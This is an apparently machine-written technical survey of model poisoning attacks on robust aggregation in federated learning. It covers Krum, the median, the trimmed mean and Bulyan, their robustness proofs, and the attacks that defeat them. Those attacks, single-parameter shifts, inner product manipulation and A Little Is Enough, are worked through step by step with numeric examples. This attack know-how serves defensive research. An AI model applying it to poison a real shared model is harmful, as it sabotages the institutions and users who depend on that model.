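# Optimized Model Poisoning Attacks on Robust Aggregation in Federated Learning

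## How federated learning combines updates and what a malicious client can change

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate clients hold and do not share. A client may be a phone, a desktop computer or an institution. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, give the example of hospitals that want a common healthcare model but will not show each other their patients' records. Each client uses its own data to compute an update, which is a long list of numbers, and sends only that update to a central server. The server merges the updates into one and uses it to change the shared model.

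Because the server never sees the data behind an update, it cannot directly tell an honest update from an invented one. Since 2017 researchers have designed robust aggregation rules, which merge updates in ways that are meant to keep a minority of bad ones from spoiling the model. Other researchers attack these rules by using optimization to find the most harmful update that a rule will let through. Both groups' work bears on how many of the rules withstand such an attacker. Researchers in both groups call a client that may send anything "Byzantine", after the Byzantine generals problem, a 1982 puzzle in distributed computing about reaching agreement when some of the parties may be traitors.

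### One training round

Suppose an attacker controls $m$ of the $n$ clients in a round, and the model has $d$ parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A round has three steps.

1. The server sends the current model $w_t$, a vector of $d$ numbers, to the clients.
2. Each honest client draws a batch of its own data and computes the gradient of the loss. The loss measures the model's error on that batch, and the gradient gives, for every parameter, how fast the loss rises when that parameter rises. The client sends this vector $g_i$ to the server. A malicious client sends any vector it likes.
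3. The server applies its aggregation rule $A$ and takes a step against the result, $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, A(g_1, \dots, g_n)$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step.

Rounds repeat until the loss stops falling. In many systems the clients send back a changed model instead of a gradient, but Fang and colleagues point out that this makes no difference for the classic rules. All clients start from the same $w_t$, so after one step client $i$ holds $w_t - \eta g_i$. The distances between these models are the distances between the gradients multiplied by $\eta$, and sorting the models by any one parameter puts them in the reverse order of their gradients. A rule that works by distances or by sorting therefore produces the same new model either way.

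The attacker also gets repeated chances, because malicious clients, like all others, receive the new model at the start of every round and can fit their next update to it. Fang and colleagues designed their attack expecting small deviations to add up over many rounds, each pushing the model against the direction in which it would otherwise move.

### Why one client is enough to control the mean

The ordinary aggregation rule is the mean, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i$, taken separately for each parameter. For example, a model might have one parameter and five clients. Four are honest and send 0.7, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.3, which average 1.025. An attacker controls the fifth and wants the server to compute −10, a large step in the wrong direction. The five updates must sum to −50 for their mean to be −10, and the honest ones sum to 4.1, so the malicious client sends −50 − 4.1 = −54.1.

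Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that one of $n$ clients can make the mean equal any vector $U$ by sending $nU$ minus the sum of all the other updates. The same method works on any weighted sum in which the malicious client's weight is not zero. A server that averages with fixed weights therefore cannot tolerate even one malicious client, so a robust rule cannot be a linear combination of the updates.

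### Krum and Multi-Krum

An obvious defense is to select the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues showed that this stops one malicious client but not two. One of the two sends a vector so remote that it pulls the average of all updates far from the honest group, and the other sends a vector at that shifted average. The average minimizes the sum of squared distances to all updates, so the server selects the second client's vector. Another defense is to examine every possible group of $n - m$ updates, where $n$ is the number of clients and $m$ is the number of malicious ones, and keep the group whose members are closest together. This is more robust, but with 100 clients of whom 20 are malicious, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ groups to examine.

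Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, keeps the idea of closeness and ignores remote updates. For each update $g_i$ the server finds the set $N(i)$ of the $n - m - 2$ other updates nearest to it and computes the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert^2 .$$

Krum outputs the single update with the lowest score, breaking ties in favour of the client with the smaller identifier. The rule requires $n > 2m + 2$. Under this condition, at least one of an update's $n - m - 2$ neighbours is honest, because at most $m$ can be malicious. A malicious update therefore cannot get a low score just by being close to other malicious updates. The server must supply $m$, which in practice is an upper limit on the expected number of malicious clients.

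Krum discards $n - 1$ updates in every round, most of them honest, which slows training. Multi-Krum averages $c$ selected updates instead of keeping one. Blanchard and colleagues defined it as running Krum repeatedly, setting aside the winner each time, until $c$ updates are selected, with $n - c > 2m + 2$. They also mentioned a faster version, which computes the scores once and averages the $c$ updates with the lowest scores, but did not prove that it is robust. *AGGREGATHOR* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2019) adopted this version and proved that training with it converges if $n \ge 2m + 3$ and $c \le n - m - 2$.

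With 50 clients, 10 of them malicious, the repeated version can average at most 27 updates and the single-pass version 38. Papers report results for "Multi-Krum" under both definitions. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, use the single pass, count one more neighbour in the score than the 2017 definition does, and allow any $n > 2m$. They call their bound on its error the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. The claim holds for their own, stricter notion of robustness but leaves out the 2019 convergence result.

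These rules are still in use. Bareilles and colleagues list several recent papers whose authors prefer Multi-Krum to Krum, and Flower, a software library for federated learning, includes Multi-Krum. Flower Labs' *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum* (2025) follows the single-pass definition with $n - m - 2$ neighbours. Its defaults are zero malicious clients and one selected update, so an operator who keeps them runs plain Krum with no allowance for an attacker.

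### Trimmed mean and median

A different family of rules handles each parameter separately. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed the two standard ones. For the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, the server sorts the $n$ values that the clients sent for parameter $j$, written $g_{(1)j} \le \dots \le g_{(n)j}$, drops the $\beta$ smallest and the $\beta$ largest, and averages what remains:

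$$\frac{1}{n - 2\beta} \sum_{i=\beta+1}^{n-\beta} g_{(i)j} .$$

The rule tolerates $m$ malicious clients when $m \le \beta < n/2$. Any malicious value that remains after trimming then lies between two honest ones, because the server has removed at least as many values from each side as the attacker can supply. Setting $\beta$ too high discards honest updates unnecessarily, and setting it below $m$ lets extreme values through.

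The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter, or the mean of the two middle values when $n$ is even. It is a trimmed mean with as much trimmed as possible, and it is practical because the server does not need to guess $m$. Malicious clients must make up less than half of the total, and the proof by Yin and colleagues requires them to be below half by a margin that depends on the number of parameters, the number of clients and the amount of data.

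Neither rule necessarily returns an update that any client sent. The median for parameter 1 may come from one client and the median for parameter 2 from another, whereas Krum returns one client's whole vector.

### Bulyan

Krum compares whole vectors, so in a large model it can miss a large change to a single parameter. Suppose two honest updates differ by 1 in each of a million parameters. Their squared distance is a million, so their distance is 1,000. A malicious update that differs from an honest one by 1,000 in a single parameter, and matches it in all the others, is also at a distance of 1,000 from it. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault described this weakness in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) and proposed Bulyan, which filters updates by distance and then filters the values of each parameter.

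Bulyan works in two stages. The server first selects $\theta = n - 2m$ updates by running Krum repeatedly and removing each winner from the pool. Then, for each parameter, it finds the median of the $\theta$ selected values and averages the $\theta - 2m$ values closest to that median. The rule requires $n \ge 4m + 3$, so it tolerates just under a quarter of the clients being malicious. At that limit, with seven clients and one attacker, the server selects five updates and averages only three values per parameter. *Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) instead describes the second stage as a trimmed mean of the selected updates, which averages the same number of values but not always the same ones.

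The extra protection takes more computing time. Without an attack, Damaskinos and colleagues measured an overhead of 19 percent for Multi-Krum and 43 percent for Bulyan compared with ordinary training in TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library. Fang and colleagues left Bulyan out of their main experiments partly because it runs Krum many times, which does not scale.

| Rule | What the server computes | Condition | Largest $m$ for $n = 100$ |
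|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | average of all updates | $m = 0$ | 0 |
| Krum | the update with the lowest score | $n > 2m + 2$ | 48 |
| Multi-Krum (single pass) | average of the $c$ updates with the lowest scores | $n \ge 2m + 3$, $c \le n - m - 2$ | 48 |
| Trimmed mean | average per parameter after dropping $\beta$ values at each end | $m \le \beta < n/2$ | 49 |
| Median | middle value per parameter | $m < n/2$, less a margin | at most 49 |
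| Bulyan | repeated Krum, then the average of the values nearest the median | $n \ge 4m + 3$ | 24 |

The proofs behind these conditions promise less than the last column suggests.

### The same five numbers under the robust rules

In the earlier example, the five clients sent −54.1, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.3. With $n = 5$ and $m = 1$, Krum adds up the squared distances from each value to its two nearest neighbours.

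| Update | Two nearest others | Krum score |
|---|---|---|
| −54.1 (malicious) | 0.7 and 0.9 | 6,028.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 and 1.2 | 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 and 1.2 | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 |
| 1.2 | 1.3 and 0.9 | 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 |
| 1.3 | 1.2 and 0.9 | 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17 |

Krum outputs 1.2, an honest update. Multi-Krum with $c = 2$ averages 1.2 and 0.9 and gets 1.05. The median is 0.9, and the trimmed mean with $\beta = 1$ drops −54.1 and 1.3 and gives about 0.93. All four results are close to the honest average of 1.025, where the plain mean had gone to −10. (Bulyan needs at least seven clients for one attacker, so it cannot run here.)

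If the malicious client sends 0.8 instead of −54.1, its two nearest neighbours are 0.7 and 0.9, each 0.1 away, so its score is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The next-best score is 0.05, so Krum outputs the attacker's value. Krum's result falls from 1.2 to 0.8 because the attacker sent a less extreme value. The median stays at 0.9, since any value below 0.9 has the same effect on it. The trimmed mean rises slightly, to about 0.97. The plain mean, at 0.98, is now closer to the honest average than Krum's output is.

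An example with five numbers can illustrate the weakness that the optimized attacks exploit, though it proves nothing about neural networks with millions of parameters. A robust rule removes the incentive to send absurd values, so an attacker who knows this looks for the most damaging value that still resembles an honest one.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker controls

An untargeted attack is meant to lower the model's accuracy on all inputs. Fang and colleagues compare the result to a denial of service, in which the model becomes useless to everyone, and suggest that a company might attack a competitor's system this way. A targeted attack is meant to cause errors on chosen inputs while leaving accuracy elsewhere intact. The best-known kind is the backdoor, where the model errs only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. The attacks on robust rules described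 below are untargeted.

In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data on the malicious clients, which then compute their updates as the protocol specifies. In model poisoning, the attacker writes the update directly. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr concentrate on model poisoning because it is stronger. A data poisoner can send only updates that some set of training examples would produce, and it is hard to find examples that produce a given malicious update. More recent work has narrowed this gap. Bareilles and colleagues cite two papers, the later from 2025, that suggest the two kinds of attack are equivalent in important respects.

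The attacker may take over real devices or register fake ones, and the mathematics is much the same either way. Studies generally assume that $m$ is less than half of $n$, because a malicious majority could behave just as an honest majority would, and the server could not tell the groups apart. The malicious clients can share information and coordinate what they send, but they cannot alter other clients' updates. The server follows the protocol.

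### What the attacker knows

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr sort attackers into four types by whether they see the honest clients' updates and whether they know the server's aggregation rule.

| | Attacker knows the aggregation rule | Attacker does not know the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker sees the honest updates** | strongest attacker; can test a malicious update against the exact set the server will receive | can measure how far honest updates spread, but must guess what the server will filter |
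| **Attacker does not see them** | knows the filter, but must estimate the honest updates | weakest attacker; has only the model and the data on the malicious clients |

The upper row is full knowledge and the lower row is partial knowledge. A partial-knowledge attacker can still estimate what the other clients are sending, because the malicious devices hold ordinary training data. The attacker can use this data to compute the updates those devices would honestly have sent, and treat them as a sample of the other clients' updates. The left-hand column allows tailored attacks, which exploit the details of a particular rule. An attacker in the right-hand column needs a rule-agnostic attack, or can tailor an attack to a likely rule and hope that it transfers to the real one. Experiments are needed to measure how much each kind of knowledge helps the attacker.

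An attacker is more likely to know the aggregation rule than to see every honest update. A service provider may well publish its rule so that clients will trust the system, as Fang and colleagues note, and anyone can read the rules in open-source libraries. To see every honest update, the attacker would need to intercept the traffic of all the other clients or break into the server, and an attacker inside the server would have little need for poisoned updates. Fang and colleagues concede that the full-knowledge attacker has limited practical relevance, as do Shejwalkar and Houmansadr.

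Researchers still study an attacker with full knowledge because that case sets an upper bound on the threat. Such an attacker can ignore part of what it sees, so its best possible attack does at least as much damage as the best possible attack with less knowledge. A rule that withstands this attacker is therefore safe against weaker ones, and a service provider, which sees all the updates, can run the test on its own system. However, the bound applies to the best possible attack, while an experiment measures only the best attack devised so far. An experiment with high damage shows that a rule can fail under full knowledge, but low damage may only mean that nobody has found the right attack yet.

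### Measuring the damage, and where it happens

Attack impact is the model's test accuracy without the attack minus its test accuracy with it, in percentage points. In an early data poisoning experiment, Yin and colleagues split MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, at random among 40 machines and reversed the labels on two of them, so that a 0 became a 9, a 1 became an 8, and so on. A simple classifier trained with the plain mean reached 88.0 percent accuracy without the attack and 76.8 percent with it, an impact of 11.2 points. Under the same attack, the classifier reached 87.2 percent with the median and 86.9 percent with the trimmed mean.

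The impact of an attack on the median is the drop from the accuracy the median reaches when every client is honest. The 88.0 percent is the mean's accuracy, so the differences of 0.8 and 1.1 points between it and the last two figures don't measure impact. A robust rule that discards honest updates can lose accuracy even without an attacker. The measured impact also depends on which model is taken as final. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr take the model with the highest accuracy in any round of training, so an attack that ruins the model late, after a good round, has little impact by their measure.

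Yin and colleagues' random split makes the clients' data independent and identically distributed (iid), meaning that every client draws from the same distribution and honest updates differ only by chance. The 2017 analysis of Krum makes the same assumption. Real clients seldom satisfy it. One hospital treats mostly children and another mostly the elderly, and people type different messages on their phones. With such non-iid data, honest updates lie further apart, which makes robust rules less effective. An honest client with unusual data looks like an outlier, so the server may discard information that no other client has. The wider spread also lets a malicious update deviate further and still look honest.

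An attacker's influence also depends on the size of the system. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are tens to hundreds of institutions, and all take part in every round. In the cross-device setting, there may be millions of phones, and the server samples a small number for each round. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr observe that earlier attack studies had considered only the cross-silo setting, which suits an attacker better. One compromised institution among 100 takes part in every round. If an attacker controls 1 percent of a million phones, or 10,000 devices, and the server samples 50 clients per round, about 60 percent of rounds will include none of the attacker's phones.

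Sampling also makes defense harder because $m$ varies from round to round. If 20 percent of all phones are malicious, a round of 50 contains 10 malicious clients on average, and a server might reasonably set Krum or the trimmed mean to tolerate 10. But in about four rounds out of ten, the sample will by chance contain more than 10 malicious clients, and the known robustness proofs for the rule will not apply.

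## What the robustness proofs leave open

A proof that Krum tolerates 11 malicious clients out of 25 shows that its output stays, on average, within a certain distance of the true gradient, and that distance grows with the variation among honest updates. It does not show that the trained model will be accurate. The proofs for the median and the trimmed mean are similar. In 2018 and 2019, researchers published two attacks that stay within such limits and still ruin the model. One puts nearly all of the permitted error into a single parameter, and the other uses it to reverse the direction of training.

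### What the proofs guarantee

Write $g$ for the true gradient, averaged over all the data the clients could draw. An honest update $g_i$ differs from $g$ because the client computes it from a random batch. Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest updates are iid and average out to $g$. If $\sigma$ is the typical noise in one parameter, the noise in a whole update has a typical length of $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$. Formally, $\mathbb{E}\lVert g_i - g\rVert^2 = d\sigma^2$, where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random batches. Under these assumptions they proved that

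$$\lVert \mathbb{E}[\text{Krum}] - g \rVert \le \kappa\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma, \qquad \kappa = \sqrt{2\left(n-m+\frac{m(n-m-2)+m^2(n-m-1)}{n-2m-2}\right)} .$$

The proof is hardest when Krum selects a malicious update. That update's score must be no higher than any honest update's. Each honest update is scored on its $n-m-2$ nearest neighbours, which leaves out $m+1$ other updates. At most $m$ of these are malicious, so at least one is honest, and it is at least as far away as every neighbour, including any malicious ones. Distances between honest updates therefore limit the honest scores, which in turn limit how far away a selected malicious update can be.

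A limit on distance guarantees the right direction only if it is shorter than the gradient itself. Suppose a model has one parameter, the gradient is 1 and the error is at most 0.3. The output then lies between 0.7 and 1.3, and the model improves. If the gradient is only 0.2, the output can be anything from −0.1 to 0.5, and a negative output moves the model the wrong way. Krum's robustness theorem therefore requires

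$$\kappa\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g \rVert .$$

This condition is hard to meet. With 25 clients, $\kappa$ is 7.2 for one malicious client, 11.3 for five and 58.6 for eleven, so with eleven attackers the true gradient has to be almost 59 times as long as the noise in a typical honest update. According to *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019), every leading robust rule of the time that relied only on statistics needed some bound of this kind.

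Yin and colleagues analysed the median and the trimmed mean in a different setting, where each client holds $s$ examples and uses all of them in every round. Their proof for the median requires gradients with bounded variance and skewness. The one for the trimmed mean requires extreme values to be exponentially rare. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) writes out how the error bounds grow with the size of the model. Leaving aside constants and the error that remains without attackers, they are

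$$\text{median: } \frac{m}{n}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{s}}, \qquad \text{trimmed mean: } \frac{m}{n}\cdot\frac{d}{\sqrt{s}} .$$

For a model with a million parameters, $d$ is a million and $\sqrt{d}$ is 1,000. Yin and colleagues proved that, for normally distributed data, no rule can reduce the error that attackers contribute below the order of $\frac{m}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{s}}$. This lower bound does not grow with $d$, and the rules based on spectral filters, discussed in their own section below, were designed to get closer to it.

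For a non-convex loss, such as a neural network's, the theorems by Yin and colleagues guarantee that the length of the true gradient falls to about $\sqrt{2}$ times the error bound in at least one round. They don't guarantee any further progress.

### Why Krum's condition fails as training converges

The gradient shrinks as training approaches a minimum of the loss, where it is zero. The noise usually remains, because even at the minimum different batches give slightly different gradients. At some point before the minimum, $\lVert g\rVert$ therefore drops below $\kappa\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ and Krum's condition fails.

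Blanchard and colleagues acknowledged this in 2017. Their convergence theorem shows that the gradient goes to zero if the condition holds at every model training might reach. They interpret the result more modestly, saying that the model reaches a region where the loss is "almost flat", meaning $\lVert g\rVert \le \kappa\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$, and where malicious clients can exploit the noise to bias the server's choice. With 11 attackers among 25 clients, the gradient in an "almost flat" region can still be 50 times as long as the noise.

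They suggest using larger batches, since averaging over $b$ examples divides the noise by $\sqrt{b}$. If the noise and gradient have the same norm with batches of 50, then meeting the condition with $\kappa = 58.6$ takes batches about 3,400 times as large, or some 172,000 examples per client per round. The required batch size grows further as the gradient shrinks.

Noise sometimes vanishes along with the gradient. A model that fits every training example perfectly has a zero gradient on each of them, so all batches agree. However, *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes vanishing variance as a non-standard assumption, and most analyses do without it. *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (2021) points out that conditions of this type are sufficient for robustness, and that researchers had not found necessary ones. When the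 condition fails, a rule's robustness is therefore unproven, and it takes a concrete attack to show that the rule breaks.

### Moving one parameter by the order of √d

*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) presented such an attack. It exploits the weakness described earlier, that distance-based rules can miss a large change to one parameter.

1. Average the honest updates to get a reference update $\bar g$.
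2. Pick one parameter $j$. The perturbation direction $e_j$ is a vector with 1 in that position and 0 everywhere else.
3. Find the largest scaling factor $\gamma$ for which the server's rule still accepts $\bar g + \gamma e_j$.
4. Send this same vector from every malicious client.

In a large model, the noise in two honest updates is nearly perpendicular, so the updates lie about $\sqrt{2d}\,\sigma$ apart, while the average $\bar g$ of the honest updates is only about $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ from each. The attacker can therefore start from $\bar g$, which is closer to the honest updates than they are to one another, and shift parameter $j$ by $\gamma$. The malicious update remains acceptable to the exhaustive search for the tightest group of $n-m$ updates while $d\sigma^2 + \gamma^2 < 2d\sigma^2$, or $\gamma < \sqrt{d}\,\sigma$.

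Krum leaves even more room. Suppose $n = 2m+3$, the smallest number of clients for which it works. The server then scores each update by its $m+1$ nearest neighbours. For a malicious update, $m-1$ of these are identical copies at distance zero, so only two honest updates add to its score, which comes to about $2(d\sigma^2 + \gamma^2)$. An honest update whose neighbours are all honest scores about $2(m+1)d\sigma^2$. The malicious one wins as long as

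$$\gamma < \sqrt{m\,d}\;\sigma .$$

For a model with 80,000 parameters and 27 malicious clients, this is about 1,500 times the typical noise in one parameter. The attacker may not need to see the honest updates. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault observe that the attacker could replace $\bar g$ with a gradient estimated from its own data.

They tested the attack on a network of that size trained on MNIST, with 30 honest clients and 27 malicious ones that attacked only during the first 50 rounds. By round 1,000, neither Krum nor a rule that picks the update with the smallest total distance to the others had recovered enough to produce a useful model. The exhaustive search, which they could run only with 11 clients, did recover. They also trained a network with a million parameters on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, with 21 honest and 18 malicious clients and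 an attack that never stopped. Krum's accuracy fell by 33 percent, the total-distance rule produced no useful model, and the exhaustive search again withstood the attack.

These results depend heavily on the learning rate. When the researchers raised the initial rate on CIFAR-10 from 0.1 to 0.5, all three rules failed. On MNIST with 9 malicious clients out of 39, Krum broke at an initial rate of 1 but withstood the attack at 0.2, though the model learned slowly. A higher rate makes the model jump further along an oversized coordinate, which can move it into a region that ordinary training does not leave. The convergence proofs still hold in that case. Training may well settle where the loss is flat, but a neural network's loss has many flat places, and some of them correspond to useless models.

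Bulyan was built to stop the single-parameter attack. Its second stage works parameter by parameter and ensures that honest values lie on both sides of every value it keeps. If the noise spreads evenly over the parameters, as the proof assumes, this keeps each parameter of the output, in expectation, within the order of $\sigma$ of any honest client's value, whereas Krum allowed $\sqrt{md}\,\sigma$. In the tests with 9 malicious clients out of 39, Bulyan matched the average of the honest updates on both datasets. This is good evidence that it stops the single-parameter attack, but the tests included no other attack. Bulyan also inherits its guarantee about direction from the rule it runs in its first stage, so if that rule is Krum, the condition on $\lVert g \rVert$ still applies.

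### Inner product manipulation

The other attack reverses the update as a whole while keeping individual parameters inconspicuous. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) bases it on the inner product $\langle a, b\rangle$ of two vectors, which is the sum of their products, parameter by parameter, and is positive when they point in broadly the same direction. When the server takes a small step against its aggregate $A$, the loss changes by about $-\eta\,\langle g, A\rangle$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the gradient of the loss. The step therefore lowers the loss if the inner product is positive but raises it if the inner product is negative, however close $A$ is to $g$.

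The attack makes this product negative. Every malicious client sends

$$-\varepsilon\,\bar g = -\frac{\varepsilon}{n-m}\sum_{i \text{ honest}} g_i ,$$

the average honest update turned around and multiplied by a positive number $\varepsilon$. In the terms used for the single-parameter attack, the reference update is $\bar g$, the perturbation direction is $-\bar g$ and the scaling factor is $1+\varepsilon$. The attacker needs full knowledge of the honest updates to compute $\bar g$ exactly.

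When the attack targets the plain mean, the server computes $\frac{n-m-\varepsilon m}{n}\,\bar g$, which points backwards when $\varepsilon > (n-m)/m$. With 11 malicious clients out of 25, this happens when $\varepsilon$ is above 1.27. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the mean still moves the model in the right direction, at about half the normal speed. The median and Krum respond quite differently to the size of $\varepsilon$.

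### Why the median gives way

The theorem about the median covers the largest possible minority, $n = 2m+1$. It assumes that honest updates share the expectation $g$ and that each parameter has a standard deviation of at least $\sigma$. If

$$\max_j |g_j| < \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n-m-1}} ,$$

the theorem states that some set of malicious updates makes $\langle g, \mathbb{E}[\text{Median}]\rangle$ negative.

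The proof treats one parameter at a time. If $g_j$ is positive, all $m$ malicious clients send values below the smallest honest value. When the server sorts the $2m+1$ values, the malicious ones fill the first $m$ places, so the median is the smallest honest value. By a result from statistics, the smallest of $n-m$ values is at least $\sigma/\sqrt{n-m-1}$ below their average. If $g_j$ is smaller than that, the median is negative on average.

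Xie and colleagues illustrate this with honest values of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, whose mean is 0.1, and malicious values of −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, which is an honest value but has the opposite sign from the honest mean.

The statistical result is valid for the honest values received in any one round, with $\sigma$ as their standard deviation. The theorem extends it to expectations, which requires a further assumption about the shape of the noise. Suppose each of 13 honest clients sends 1 with probability 1 percent and 0 otherwise. The mean of 0.01 is below the theorem's threshold of 0.029, but the median can never be negative because no honest value is. This is an extreme case of lopsided noise. For bell-shaped noise, the attack is stronger than the theorem implies. The smallest of 13 values lies on average 1.67$\sigma$ below the mean, so the attack reverses the sign of the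 expected median when $|g_j|$ is below 1.67$\sigma$. Even five malicious clients among 25 can reverse it when $|g_j|$ is below about 0.31$\sigma$.

### Why Krum gives way

Krum rejects values that lie far out, so here the attacker uses a small $\varepsilon$. The theorem covers $n = 2m+3$ and makes three further assumptions:

- every honest update lies within $\lVert \bar g\rVert$ of the honest mean;
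- any two honest updates are at least $\beta$ apart, and $\varepsilon\lVert\bar g\rVert \le \beta$;
- there are enough honest clients, $n-m > 2(\varepsilon+2)^2/\varepsilon^2 + 2$.

Krum then selects $-\varepsilon\bar g$, and its inner product with $g$ is negative on average.

The proof compares the scores of malicious and honest updates. A malicious update has $m-1$ identical copies at distance zero, so only two honest neighbours contribute to its score. Each is at most $(2+\varepsilon)\lVert\bar g\rVert$ away, so the score is at most $2(2+\varepsilon)^2\lVert\bar g\rVert^2$. An honest update has no copies, and all of its $n-m-2$ neighbours are at least $\varepsilon\lVert\bar g\rVert$ away, so its score is at least $(n-m-2)\,\varepsilon^2\lVert\bar g\rVert^2$. With enough clients, the honest scores exceed the malicious one.

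The worked example has six honest values, 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, with a mean of about 0.217. Three malicious clients each send −0.1, which corresponds to $\varepsilon \approx 0.46$. Krum scores each value by adding up the squared distances to its four nearest neighbours.

| Update | Four nearest others | Krum score |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 (malicious, three copies) | −0.1, −0.1, 0, 0.02 | 0.0244 |
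| 0 | 0.02 and the three copies of −0.1 | 0.0304 |
| 0.02 | 0 and the three copies of −0.1 | 0.0436 |
| 0.14 | 0.02, 0.26, 0, 0.38 | 0.1060 |
| 0.26 | 0.14, 0.38, 0.02, 0.5 | 0.1440 |
| 0.38 | 0.26, 0.5, 0.14, 0.02 | 0.2160 |
| 0.5 | 0.38, 0.26, 0.14, 0.02 | 0.4320 |

Krum outputs −0.1. The median of the nine values is 0.02 and their plain mean is 0.11, so both keep the correct sign under an attack that reverses the sign of Krum's output. If the malicious clients had sent −1 instead, their score would have been 2.04 and Krum would have output 0.14.

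The attack works in this example even though none of the three listed assumptions holds. Xie and colleagues note that their assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, and they are much stricter than the attack needs in practice. The theorem requires more than 884 honest clients at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and more than 20 at $\varepsilon = 1$.

The approximation behind the single-parameter attack gives a more realistic threshold. If Krum accepts any shift shorter than $\sqrt{m}$ times the length of the honest noise, an attacker can reverse the update whenever $(1+\varepsilon)\lVert\bar g\rVert < \sqrt{m}\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$. With 11 malicious clients out of 25 and noise as long as the gradient, every $\varepsilon$ below about 2.3 should work. The proof by Blanchard and colleagues rules out a reversal only when the gradient is more than 59 times as long as the noise. By this estimate, the attack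 works when the gradient is less than about three times as long as the noise. Neither argument shows whether a reversal is possible between those two ratios.

### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Xie and colleagues trained a network with four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They used 25 clients with batches of 50 images and averaged each result over ten runs. They began the attacks after the model had made some progress in training. In every round from then on, they replaced randomly chosen honest updates with malicious ones, 12 against the median and 11 against Krum, the most that each rule allows.

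| Rule | Malicious clients | $\varepsilon$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 12 of 25 | 10 | fails |
| Median | 12 of 25 | 0.1 | fails |
| Median | 12 of 25 | 0 | stops improving |
| Median | 12 of 25 | −10 | withstands the attack |
| Krum | 11 of 25 | 0.1, 0.5 and 1 | fails |
| Krum | 11 of 25 | 10 | withstands the attack |

They show the outcomes as curves of accuracy and loss and don't state the attack impact in percentage points. The pattern for Krum fits the estimated threshold if the noise was between about 0.6 and 3.3 times as long as the honest mean. This pattern does not test the theorem about Krum, because none of the four values of $\varepsilon$ can satisfy the theorem's assumptions with only 14 honest clients.

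The median failed at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ as well as at 10, although the theorem's proof relies on extreme values. With 12 identical malicious values and 13 honest ones, the median equals the malicious value whenever honest values lie on both sides of it. Near a flat region this is true of most parameters, so at a small $\varepsilon$ the server's update is mostly $-\varepsilon\bar g$ and the model drifts slowly backwards. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the update is zero for those parameters and the model barely moves. At a large $\varepsilon$, the malicious values lie beyond all the honest ones and the median is the honest value closest to them, which is the worst result the attacker can force. Making the malicious values more extreme doesn't change the median further, so the attacker has no reason to limit $\varepsilon$. Krum, however, doesn't select such extreme updates because they are too far from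 their two honest neighbours.

### Why earlier tests missed these failures

The conference version of the Krum paper, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), tested Krum against an "omniscient" attacker. According to Xie and colleagues, this attacker sent the negative of the gradient, scaled up by a large factor, which amounts to inner product manipulation with a large $\varepsilon$. Krum easily discards such long vectors, but the experiments did not include the short vectors in the same direction that Krum accepts.

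Yin and colleagues tested the median using reversed labels, which left a different gap. Xie and colleagues think these labels very likely produced values on both sides of the honest ones, where they partly cancel out. An effective attack on the median puts every malicious value on the same side.

Xie and colleagues say they do not dispute the earlier theorems. They argue that a bound on the distance from the honest mean is not enough to secure training, and they propose a new definition of tolerance, $\langle g, \mathbb{E}[A]\rangle \ge 0$. For Krum, this differs less from earlier work than it seems to, because the 2017 definition of robustness already required a strictly positive inner product, and Krum provably has one whenever its variance condition holds. The attack therefore succeeds only where that condition fails, which both groups expect to happen near the end of training. The new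 definition is also weak by itself, since a rule that always outputs zero satisfies it but never trains the model.

Later defenses have tried to reduce the noise at its source. With distributed momentum, each client sends a running average of its gradients over many rounds. The noise partly cancels in this average, while the common direction remains. With a typical momentum coefficient of 0.9 and a slowly changing gradient, the noise shrinks to about 23 percent of its former length. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* summarizes experiments published in 2021 in which momentum helped some robust rules against inner product manipulation and against A Little Is Enough, another 2019 attack. The noise reduction is still far smaller than the factor of 59 in Krum's proof.

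## Hiding inside the natural variation of honest updates: A Little Is Enough

Honest updates differ because each client computes its own from different data. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) hides malicious updates within this variation. The attacker measures how much the honest values of each parameter vary, then shifts every parameter by roughly that much, in the same direction in every round. An honest client can easily be that far from the average by chance. The malicious shifts add up, however, whereas honest deviations mostly cancel out across clients and rounds.

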